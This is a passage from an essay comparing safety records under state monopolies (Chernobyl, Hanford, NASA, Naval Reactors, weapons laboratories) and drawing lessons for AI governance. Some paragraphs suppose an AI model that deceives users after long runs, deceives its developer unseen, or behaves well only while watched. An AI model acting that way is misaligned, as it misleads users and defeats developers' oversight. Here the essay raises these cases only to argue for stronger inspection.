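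At the end of 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the effect of the graphite directly. Others measured it at about the same time while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The commissions overseeing the two startups proposed lengthening the rods and limiting how many rods operators could raise completely. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that triggering the emergency system could speed up the reaction, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

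NIKIET (1984) described the measurements in a letter of February 2, which identified the sender and recipient organizations by post-office-box codes. According to the IAEA, NIKIET also told all RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. The limit never came into force, and NIKIET did not redesign the rods. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The proposed limit was also too weak, since it would have allowed reactors to run with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

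Engineers had therefore found the fault and several possible remedies more than two years before the accident. Within six weeks of the accident, the industry announced plans to put extra absorbers in every RBMK, keep the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core and double the minimum number of rods. It later added emergency rods that could enter the core in 2.5 seconds.

### The test at Chernobyl

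On April 25, 1986, the staff of the fourth reactor began reducing its power to test whether a turbine slowing down after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps running until diesel generators took over. This was supposed to be one of the plant's safety features, but nobody had shown that it worked before the reactor went into service in December 1983.

That afternoon Kiev's grid controllers asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours. Shortly after midnight the reactor's heat output fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. Operators raised many of the control rods to restore it, but went ahead with the test after reaching only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

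A calculation after the accident showed that the rods still in the core were equivalent to only eight control rods, well below the minimum of 15. The operators probably didn't know this. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 meters from their controls and had become unreliable.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., and for 36 seconds no one needed to act. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, alarms went off because the power was rising too fast. Fuel overheated and broke apart, and several tubes burst. The designers had planned for no more than two bursting at once. Steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which jammed the control rods halfway down.

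The rods may not be the whole explanation. A 1990 NIKIET study confirmed that lowering them would have raised the power in parts of the core, but found the rise too small to destroy the fuel without some other cause. That finding calls for caution because NIKIET had designed the rods, and the commission doubted that its calculations were accurate enough. The IAEA says only that the rods were probably a decisive factor.

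The nuclear industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, reports in *Chernobyl Accident 1986* that two workers died on the night of the accident and another 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks. It cites UNSCEAR's conclusion that radiation caused some 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, and that scientists have not demonstrated any other major harm to public health from radiation. Kate Brown argues in *Manual for Survival* (2019) that this leaves out a great deal of illness, but some radiation scientists dispute her claim.

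### The first explanation and the second

In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented their government's official report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), to foreign experts in Vienna. They said the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers had about a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), and relied mainly on this account. The advisers praised the "frank and open presentation" and stressed the operators' violations, though they also mentioned design weaknesses.

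The Soviet delegation had not told them how the rods could raise the power. Western analysts worked that out for themselves. Some of them used the figures from Vienna to model the accident and could not reproduce such a violent surge, so they looked for another mechanism and suggested the rods. Soviet experts confirmed the effect publicly in 1987. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame to the design and the inspection system, and corrected several of their earlier statements about the operators:

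| What the advisers said in 1986 | What they said in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system broke the rules | The chief engineer could approve this, and had; it did not affect the accident |
| An automatic shutdown that the staff had blocked would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed them to block it, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
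| Too few rods were in the core | True, but this mattered mainly for reasons that the staff did not know |

The advisers still thought it reprehensible that the staff had changed the test on the spot, when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned, and they criticized how casually the staff had switched off protective systems. Dyatlov accepted neither report. In another article in Nuclear Engineering International, he complained that the second report still contained a mistake about the cooling water's temperature that he had pointed out to the agency in 1987.

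Soviet specialists reached the better explanation long before the IAEA. On May 1, 1986, V. P. Volkov, head of the Kurchatov Institute's RBMK safety research group, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design, not the operators, had caused the accident. Eight days later he wrote to the country's leaders. By the end of May, experts at the Ministry of Power had also blamed the rods, along with other design faults and a violation by the staff.

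In June a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov met twice to consider the causes. His own institute had been responsible for the reactor's physics. The council blamed the staff, and its decisions shaped what the delegation told the IAEA. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each in labor camps.

### Testing the charges against monopoly

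The Soviet nuclear program showed the complacency that critics of monopoly expect. A. K. Kalugin, of the Kurchatov Institute, wrote in 1990 that the long record of the military reactors had persuaded people that "one only has to write correct reactor operating instructions to guarantee safety." He called those reactors accident-free, which is hard to reconcile with the 1949 accident at Mayak's reactor. Secrecy made complacency easier, because civilian engineers could not learn from accidents they had not been told about.

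The industry had no competitor at home, but its managers had little slack and no Hicksian "quiet life," because its owner demanded electricity on a schedule. A government decree of 1966 called for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, and power stations rewarded and punished staff in ways that encouraged them to put planned output ahead of safety. This is a serious problem for the argument that a single AI developer could take its time, because removing a developer's rivals gives it slack only if its owner lets it use the time.

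The Ministry of Power could cross-check the reactor's designers, but only to a limited extent. It was a separate organization with capable experts and a good reason to blame the designers instead of its own staff. Its experts had identified the faulty rods within about five weeks of the Chernobyl accident, but they had to argue their case before a council whose chairman ran one of the institutes they were criticizing. Before the accident, the most important warnings came from the Leningrad and Ignalina plants, which the Ministry of Medium Machine Building operated, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. Having a second organization helped little because Medium Machine Building controlled the evidence and had more influence over how it was judged.

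Before 1986, the designers' critics mostly failed because nobody had to act on what they wrote. The physicists who measured the effect of the control rods reported it, and their superiors agreed that it was real. A competitor, an independent inspector or a newspaper might have forced those superiors to fix it. After the accident, however, officials suppressed the critics' conclusions in their accounts to the public and the IAEA.

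The strongest evidence is of a captive inspectorate. Even after it became a separate committee, it belonged to the same government that built the plants and needed the electricity. Shteynberg's commission found that it lacked a legal basis, staff, money and any economic means of pressuring the plants. The rules were reasonably good. If the designers had followed the rule on listing violations, Chernobyl's staff might have learned what was wrong with their reactor.

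The secret police were more independent of the industry. In February 1979 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported to the Communist Party's leaders that builders at Chernobyl were departing from the plans and doing shoddy work. His report was secret too, so the people living nearby got no warning from it.

### Monopoly, dictatorship or poverty

Competition with other countries explains much less about Chernobyl than about Mayak. The Soviet Union wanted to be admired for its nuclear power, but no rival would have overtaken it if it had shut down its RBMK reactors for a few months to change the control rods. It would, however, have lost electricity that the plan required. Annual targets could therefore cause much of the harm that people attribute to races.

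Several other causes were present alongside the monopoly. The Soviet Union was poorer than its Western rivals, and its computers were badly out of date. Models detailed enough to calculate the reactor's behavior first became available shortly before the accident. Censorship kept news of earlier accidents from the public. Under one-party rule, no opposition could question a minister and no court could order a ministry to release its documents.

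An American accident suggests that a company can fail to warn reactor operators of a known danger even when it has no monopoly. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company in early 1978 to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made a similar mistake, and about half of the core melted.

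Babcock & Wilcox had three American competitors and an independent federal regulator, and the warning still did not reach the people who needed it. The failure to tell operators about Leningrad and Ignalina is therefore weak evidence against monopoly in particular. The two countries differed more in how they responded to accidents. By the end of 1979, the American industry had set up an institute through which its plants shared accident reports and inspected one another. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the Soviet Union had made at most very limited changes after its own earlier accidents. In a foreword to their report, the agency's director general added that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island either.

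In France, the state company EDF has run nearly all the power reactors for decades, and the country had no fully independent nuclear regulator until 2006. Some fuel melted at EDF's Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980, but France has had no accident on the scale of Chernobyl. So a state monopoly over power reactors does not inevitably lead to such a disaster, at least in a rich democracy. But most of EDF's reactors are based on a design by Westinghouse, an American company with competitors, so France also benefited from competition elsewhere.

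These comparisons suggest that a monopoly alone was not enough to cause the Soviet disasters, though it may still have contributed to them. There was only one Soviet program, so nobody can compare it with the program of a Soviet Union that had several independent reactor builders, or of a democratic Soviet Union that had a single builder.

### What would carry over to AI

An AI monopolist in a democracy would have critics that Medium Machine Building never faced. Journalists could publish leaks, courts could demand documents, voters could replace the officials in charge, and a researcher who quit could speak on television. The monopolist would also have far better computers. Anyone who uses Chernobyl to predict what a single American AI company would do leaves out these differences.

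A secret government project would lose some of these protections, because classification laws can stop employees from talking and make it harder for courts and journalists to obtain documents. If the same department built the models, set their deadlines and appointed their inspectors, it would resemble Medium Machine Building in the ways that mattered most at Chernobyl. An elected government can set such deadlines too, especially if it has promised to beat a foreign rival.

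The rule about 15 rods has a close parallel in AI. Suppose a project's researchers found that a model deceived its users when it ran for more than ten hours without a restart. They might tell an army or a hospital to restart it every eight hours but keep the reason secret. On a busy day, someone would probably skip the restart, thinking it only kept the system running smoothly. An independent inspector could insist that the project tell everyone who used the model about the danger, or fix it before anyone used the model.

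Outside inspectors of an AI project would also lack two advantages that inspectors of the RBMK could have had. First, Soviet regulations already required an emergency system that stopped the chain reaction quickly and reliably, so an honest inspector could have failed the reactor by comparing its design with the rules. Nobody has yet written equally clear rules for a safe AI model. Second, the Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long, because instruments at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout on April 28, 1986. Foreign instruments could not detect an AI system deceiving its developer inside a closed laboratory.

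## State monopolies in the United States, safe and unsafe

The Soviet Union had both a state monopoly and a dictatorship, so its nuclear record doesn't show the effects of either one alone. The United States also put state monopolies in charge of dangerous technologies, but it had elections, independent courts and a free press. Some of these monopolies made mistakes very like the Soviet ones, but one of them, the Navy's reactor program, has run for more than 70 years without a reactor accident.

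### One agency to promote and police

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to develop atomic energy. The AEC owned the weapons plants and hired companies to run them. From 1954 it also had to license nuclear power stations and encourage private companies to build them. An official who found a serious fault in a reactor would embarrass an industry that the agency was trying to create.

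In 1965 experts working for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large power reactor might kill as many as 45,000 people. The agency did not publish the study until 1973, after opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue. In 1972 it held public hearings on emergency cooling, which is supposed to stop a reactor's fuel from melting if a pipe breaks. Critics cross-examined specialists from the AEC's own laboratories, and several testified that they doubted the agency's assumptions, in a kind of hearing that engineers with similar doubts about Chernobyl's reactors never had.

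Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave the licensing of power stations to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotion of nuclear energy to a separate agency. But the commission had no authority over most of the weapons plants. The Department of Energy eventually took over these plants and continued to inspect its own work.

### Hanford and Mayak

The Hanford plant in Washington State made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and for much of the later American arsenal. A federally funded study, the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, estimated in the 1990s what the plant had released. Its figures can be set beside those for Mayak:

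| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to the river | About 4,000 petabecquerels, 1944–1971, mostly short-lived | About 100 petabecquerels, 1949–1956, much of it long-lived |
| Largest known release to the air | About 27 petabecquerels of iodine-131, mostly 1944–1947 | About 740 petabecquerels in the 1957 explosion, most of which fell near the tank |
| People moved because of contamination | None | About 18,000 |
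| Public disclosure | 1986 | 1989 for the explosion |

The river figures make Hanford look far worse than it was. Most of the radioactive material Hanford released into the Columbia River, one of the largest in North America, lost half its radioactivity within a day. The Techa is a small river, and it received strontium and cesium that stay dangerous for decades.

The iodine was the more serious danger at Hanford, because it fell on pasture, got into milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. In 2004 Scott Davis and colleagues published a study of 3,440 people who had lived near the plant as children. They found no sign that thyroid disease was more common among those with higher estimated doses. The researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later, so this doesn't prove that nobody fell ill. The Techa studies, however, did find extra cancer deaths.

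Hanford released most of its radioactive iodine while workers were hurrying to make the first bombs. They dissolved the used fuel before much of the iodine had decayed, and the chimneys had no filters for it. Releases fell sharply once managers let the fuel cool for longer and installed filters. As at Mayak, much of the worst pollution resulted from the race to build bombs.

The arms race does not excuse the plant's secrecy. In December 1949 the plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, as an experiment to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. This "Green Run" released roughly 8,000 curies (0.3 petabecquerels) of iodine-131, and nobody warned the people living downwind. The public learned of it in 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents after pressure from journalists and local campaigners. It had stayed secret for 36 years, four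 years longer than the Mayak explosion.

Hanford was also careless with its waste. In 1973 an underground tank leaked about 435,000 liters over roughly seven weeks, while staff recorded the falling level but did not act on it. Democracy therefore did not prevent secrecy or complacency inside a weapons monopoly, though it gave outsiders legal ways to force the release of the documents.

### NASA accepts its own warnings

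For decades, NASA was the only American organization that could put people into orbit. It lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven people aboard. The race to the moon was long over by then, so no Soviet rival was forcing NASA to hurry.

Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets because cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognize the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. NASA engineers had judged the design unacceptable.

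The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. NASA asked the company to reassess. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the commission that his colleagues asked for about five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. They then said the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended a launch. The commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original advice or their continued objections.

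A monopoly can put pressure on its suppliers as well as its staff. NASA was the only customer for these boosters, so Thiokol had a strong commercial reason to please it. NASA's monopoly also created schedule pressure. The agency had promised to carry nearly all the country's satellites on the shuttle and was trying to reach 24 flights a year, although it had managed only nine in 1985. Its customers had few other rockets to use, so a delay to one flight held up many of them.

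The Columbia accident began when a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process "the normalization of deviance," and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains how she applies it to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Each time a shuttle returns safely with a fault, the fault looks more normal, and people need stronger evidence to object to it.

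A large piece of foam had also come off two flights earlier, in October 2002. The board found that NASA kept flying partly because it wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. After Columbia's foam strike, the chair of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

Engineers wanted pictures of the space shuttle Columbia's wing, which foam had struck during launch, while the shuttle was in orbit. Spaceflight Now, which reproduces the investigation board's account, lists three separate requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers refused the requests because nobody had shown that there was a danger, and the engineers could not show it without the pictures. The engineers had to rely on a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than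 the objects the model was designed for.

NASA's safety staff were mostly silent. Shuttle managers paid for much of their work, and one official held four overlapping jobs in which he was supposed to check his own activities. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

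NASA was able to stop flying shuttles for 32 months after the fatal Challenger accident and for almost 30 months after the fatal Columbia accident. Few companies could stop their main business for that long, although Boeing survived about 20 months with its 737 MAX grounded in the United States. Before the accidents, however, NASA would not delay Challenger's launch until a warmer day or request a photograph of Columbia in orbit to check for damage.

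### How the Navy runs its reactors

The Navy has had its own reactor monopoly since 1948. At the end of 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), usually called Naval Reactors, was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 years of combined reactor service. Its ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, and the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the total above 179 million by April 2026.

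The environmental record is also good. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the ships and their bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971. The Green Run, a single experiment, released about four million times that amount of radioactivity.

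Mueller and his colleagues work for the program, so they are reporting on their own work. Results from state monitoring and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveys match their findings, but the latest EPA surveys date from 2005.

The phrase "no reactor accident" also leaves out the Navy's loss of two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with a combined 228 people aboard. The cause of Scorpion's loss is still disputed. Investigators thought that Thresher had probably flooded through a failed pipe, which led its reactor to shut down. The reactor did no radiation damage, but without its power the crew could not drive the submarine to the surface.

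Admiral Hyman Rickover headed the program for more than 33 years, and most of its methods are his:

- **Central technical authority.** A small headquarters makes all major technical decisions, from design to disposal. It stations its own representatives at laboratories and shipyards, so it does not depend only on what contractors choose to report.
- **Long tenure.** Directors serve at least eight years, so they are usually still in charge when the effects of their decisions appear. The program also records the reason for every technical requirement.
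- **Selection and training.** Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his successors have kept up the practice. Officers spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor. Before they can become a ship's engineer, they must pass an examination set by headquarters.
- **Separate reporting lines.** A captain commands the ship and answers to the fleet, but Naval Reactors sets the limits within which the crew may run the reactor. A captain who wants to sail on time cannot relax them.

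Rickover insisted that operators learn why a rule exists as well as what it requires. Chernobyl's operators did not know the real reason for their rule on control rods.

Even so, Naval Reactors designs reactors, sets the standards and checks compliance, jobs that critics of the AEC wanted to separate. It may avoid the AEC's conflict of interest partly because it has no industry to promote, its operators live close to the reactors, and foreign ports would turn its ships away after a serious accident.

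These methods do not stop people from cheating. In 2007 inspectors found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. The Navy removed the captain. The checks failed for weeks, but another layer of inspection caught the failure before it did any harm.

Rickover's power had its own dangers. Strong support in Congress helped him stay in office until he was 82, despite admirals who wanted him gone. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting tens of thousands of dollars in gifts from a submarine builder. A program that depends so much on one person is unsafe if that person's technical judgment is poor, and Rickover would have been hard to replace if his had been.

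The Army also ran small reactors in those years, with less success. In January 1961 its SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three men after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The design allowed a single rod to cause a runaway reaction, and rods had been sticking for months. The AEC, the Army and a contractor split responsibility for the reactor. The Army and Navy programs both belonged to the government and worked under the AEC, so the difference in their records probably had more to do with how people ran them than with state ownership.

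### The same monopoly in another navy

The Soviet submarine fleet offers another comparison, because it was also a state monopoly and faced the same rivalry at sea. The Soviet Union and later Russia built about 250 nuclear submarines, most with two reactors, so their operating experience is broadly comparable in size to the American fleet's. Three of their reactor accidents killed 27 people:

- In July 1961 the submarine K-19 lost the water that cooled one of its reactors. It had no built-in backup system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one from spare pipe. Eight died of radiation within three weeks.
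- In May 1968 fuel overheated in K-27, which used liquid metal for cooling, and nine men died.
- In August 1985 workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid too far, with the control rods attached. The reactor exploded and killed ten.

There were other reactor accidents. In 1965, workers refueling the submarine K-11 had set off a runaway reaction by making much the same mistake with the lid, and twenty years later the industry still had not made the operation safe.

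The Soviet navy was also trying to catch up. The first American nuclear submarine, Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955, and the first Soviet one did not run on nuclear power until 1958. Soviet shipyards hurried K-19 into service in response to American missile submarines. The American lead gave Rickover some room for caution, as the race models predict, although his own program was also moving fast.

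Several Soviet design bureaus competed to design submarines, but this competition did not make the submarines safe. Different ministries built the reactors and the hulls, and the navy had limited power to refuse the finished vessels. The Americans had fewer reactor designers and a single organization responsible for each reactor throughout its life. Secrecy added to the danger for Soviet crews, who often could not learn about accidents on other submarines.

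The two fleets differed in wealth, haste, secrecy and how far responsibility was divided, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed to one fleet having so many more accidents. But monopoly alone cannot explain the difference, because both fleets were monopolies.

### A model for NASA

The Columbia board used Naval Reactors as one of its main examples of how to manage a dangerous technology. It also studied SUBSAFE, a flooding-prevention program that the Navy began two months after losing the submarine Thresher. In both programs, the people who control the technical rules are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. A manager who wants an exception has to ask someone who will not benefit from a faster launch.

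The board also admired how Naval Reactors handles disagreement. Naval Reactors expects its managers to look for weaknesses themselves when nobody offers a minority opinion. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident, while NASA had no comparable training on its own disasters.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Congress later questioned the director of Naval Reactors and other witnesses about such models.

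Knowing about a good safety model was not enough to prevent the loss of Columbia. According to NASA (2003), the agency began a formal safety exchange with the Navy in August 2002, five months before the shuttle's last launch.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss before it retired in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 shuttle flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68 percent chance of completing 22 flights safely without any reforms.

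The board's third example suggests that outside checks can matter more than competition. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this review, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, where companies compete. The rockets and payloads differed, so the review may not explain the whole gap.

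### Two laboratories with one owner

A state can also create competition inside its own monopoly. Early on, Rickover had Westinghouse develop a reactor cooled by pressurized water and General Electric develop one cooled by liquid metal. The Navy compared the two at sea, in Nautilus and Seawolf, and then chose pressurized water for every later ship.

The nuclear weapons program made rivalry between its laboratories permanent. Los Alamos had designed the first American bombs, but the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. In September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, although its scientific advisers had earlier opposed the idea. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, but by 1960 it had produced a warhead small enough for the Navy's Polaris missiles.

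The Soviet Union followed in 1955 by setting up a second weapons laboratory in the Urals, now at Snezhinsk. Some of its scientists came from the first laboratory, at Sarov. The two laboratories competed for assignments and reviewed each other's designs for the ministry that owned both.

The American laboratories compete to design new warheads and look for weaknesses in each other's proposals. This scrutiny matters more now that the United States no longer tests weapons by exploding them. Its last such test was in 1992. Specialists at one laboratory review the other's assessment of its weapons, and they have the secret data and experience to challenge the calculations. In 2015 a National Academies committee found that these reviews worked well. It was more worried about competition in design, because the laboratories had rarely built prototypes of rival designs since the Cold War.

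These laboratories are partial evidence against the worry that teams with the same owner would agree on what to say. The University of California managed both for more than 50 years, yet they remained serious rivals. Each had its own leaders, reputation and claim to future work, so each could gain by finding mistakes in the other's designs. Japan's regional power companies had separate owners but little to gain by exposing one another.

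A second laboratory did not catch every fault. In the 1960s, it turned out that a safety device in the Navy's Polaris warheads could jam, which would have stopped many of the warheads from exploding. Los Alamos could criticize the design throughout, but the fault developed as the warheads aged.

Keeping a second laboratory is expensive. Livermore's budget is now around $3 billion a year, although much of that pays for research unrelated to checking Los Alamos's work. In 1995 a government task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere while keeping enough expertise there for independent review. President Clinton kept both laboratories.

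Rivalry also produced more weapons and more tests. In his memoirs, the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalls that in 1962 the two Soviet laboratories had built large hydrogen devices so similar that he thought it pointless to test both. He expected the fallout from such a test to eventually kill thousands of people, and he begged the minister, Efim Slavsky, to cancel one. The laboratories could correct each other's physics, but neither could overrule the ministry that owned them, and it tested both devices.

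If an AI monopolist divided its chips between two such laboratories, each would be more than half as capable as a single laboratory with all the chips, because capability grows slowly with computing power. But if the monopolist rewarded whichever laboratory produced the more powerful model first, the two would race each other as competing developers do. To prevent this, it would have to give credit for finding faults and make it impossible for either laboratory to launch a model without the other's review.

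### What may not carry over

These cases are a small and biased sample. Hanford, NASA and Naval Reactors are famous because something went very wrong or unusually well, and the Columbia board was looking for successful organizations to copy. Readers therefore can't estimate how often state monopolies are safe by counting the safe and unsafe cases.

Rickover also worked with physics that was mostly understood. His engineers could calculate how a reactor would respond when a control rod moved, and build it to stay stable without quick action by the crew. AI researchers cannot yet calculate from a model's weights whether it will deceive its users, so a central technical authority for AI would have much less to base its standards on.

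Reactor failures are usually easier to detect than failures in an AI model. Instruments pick up radiation, and Mueller and colleagues can test harbor mud for tiny traces of cobalt-60. Hanford's managers had measurements of the iodine, though they hid them from the public. If an AI model behaved well only while someone was watching, even its developers could lack measurements of the problem.

Naval Reactors has also had many chances to learn from the same kind of machine. According to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, the program had operated 273 reactors of 33 designs, and DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* gives a total of more than 7,700 reactor-years. If the risk had been constant and the years independent, this record would make an accident risk above about 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year unlikely, at 95 percent confidence. An AI developer that had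 safely trained 20 frontier models could rule out only a risk above about 14 percent per model at the same confidence level. Even that would assume that the next model was no more dangerous than the last, although developers train each new model to be more capable.
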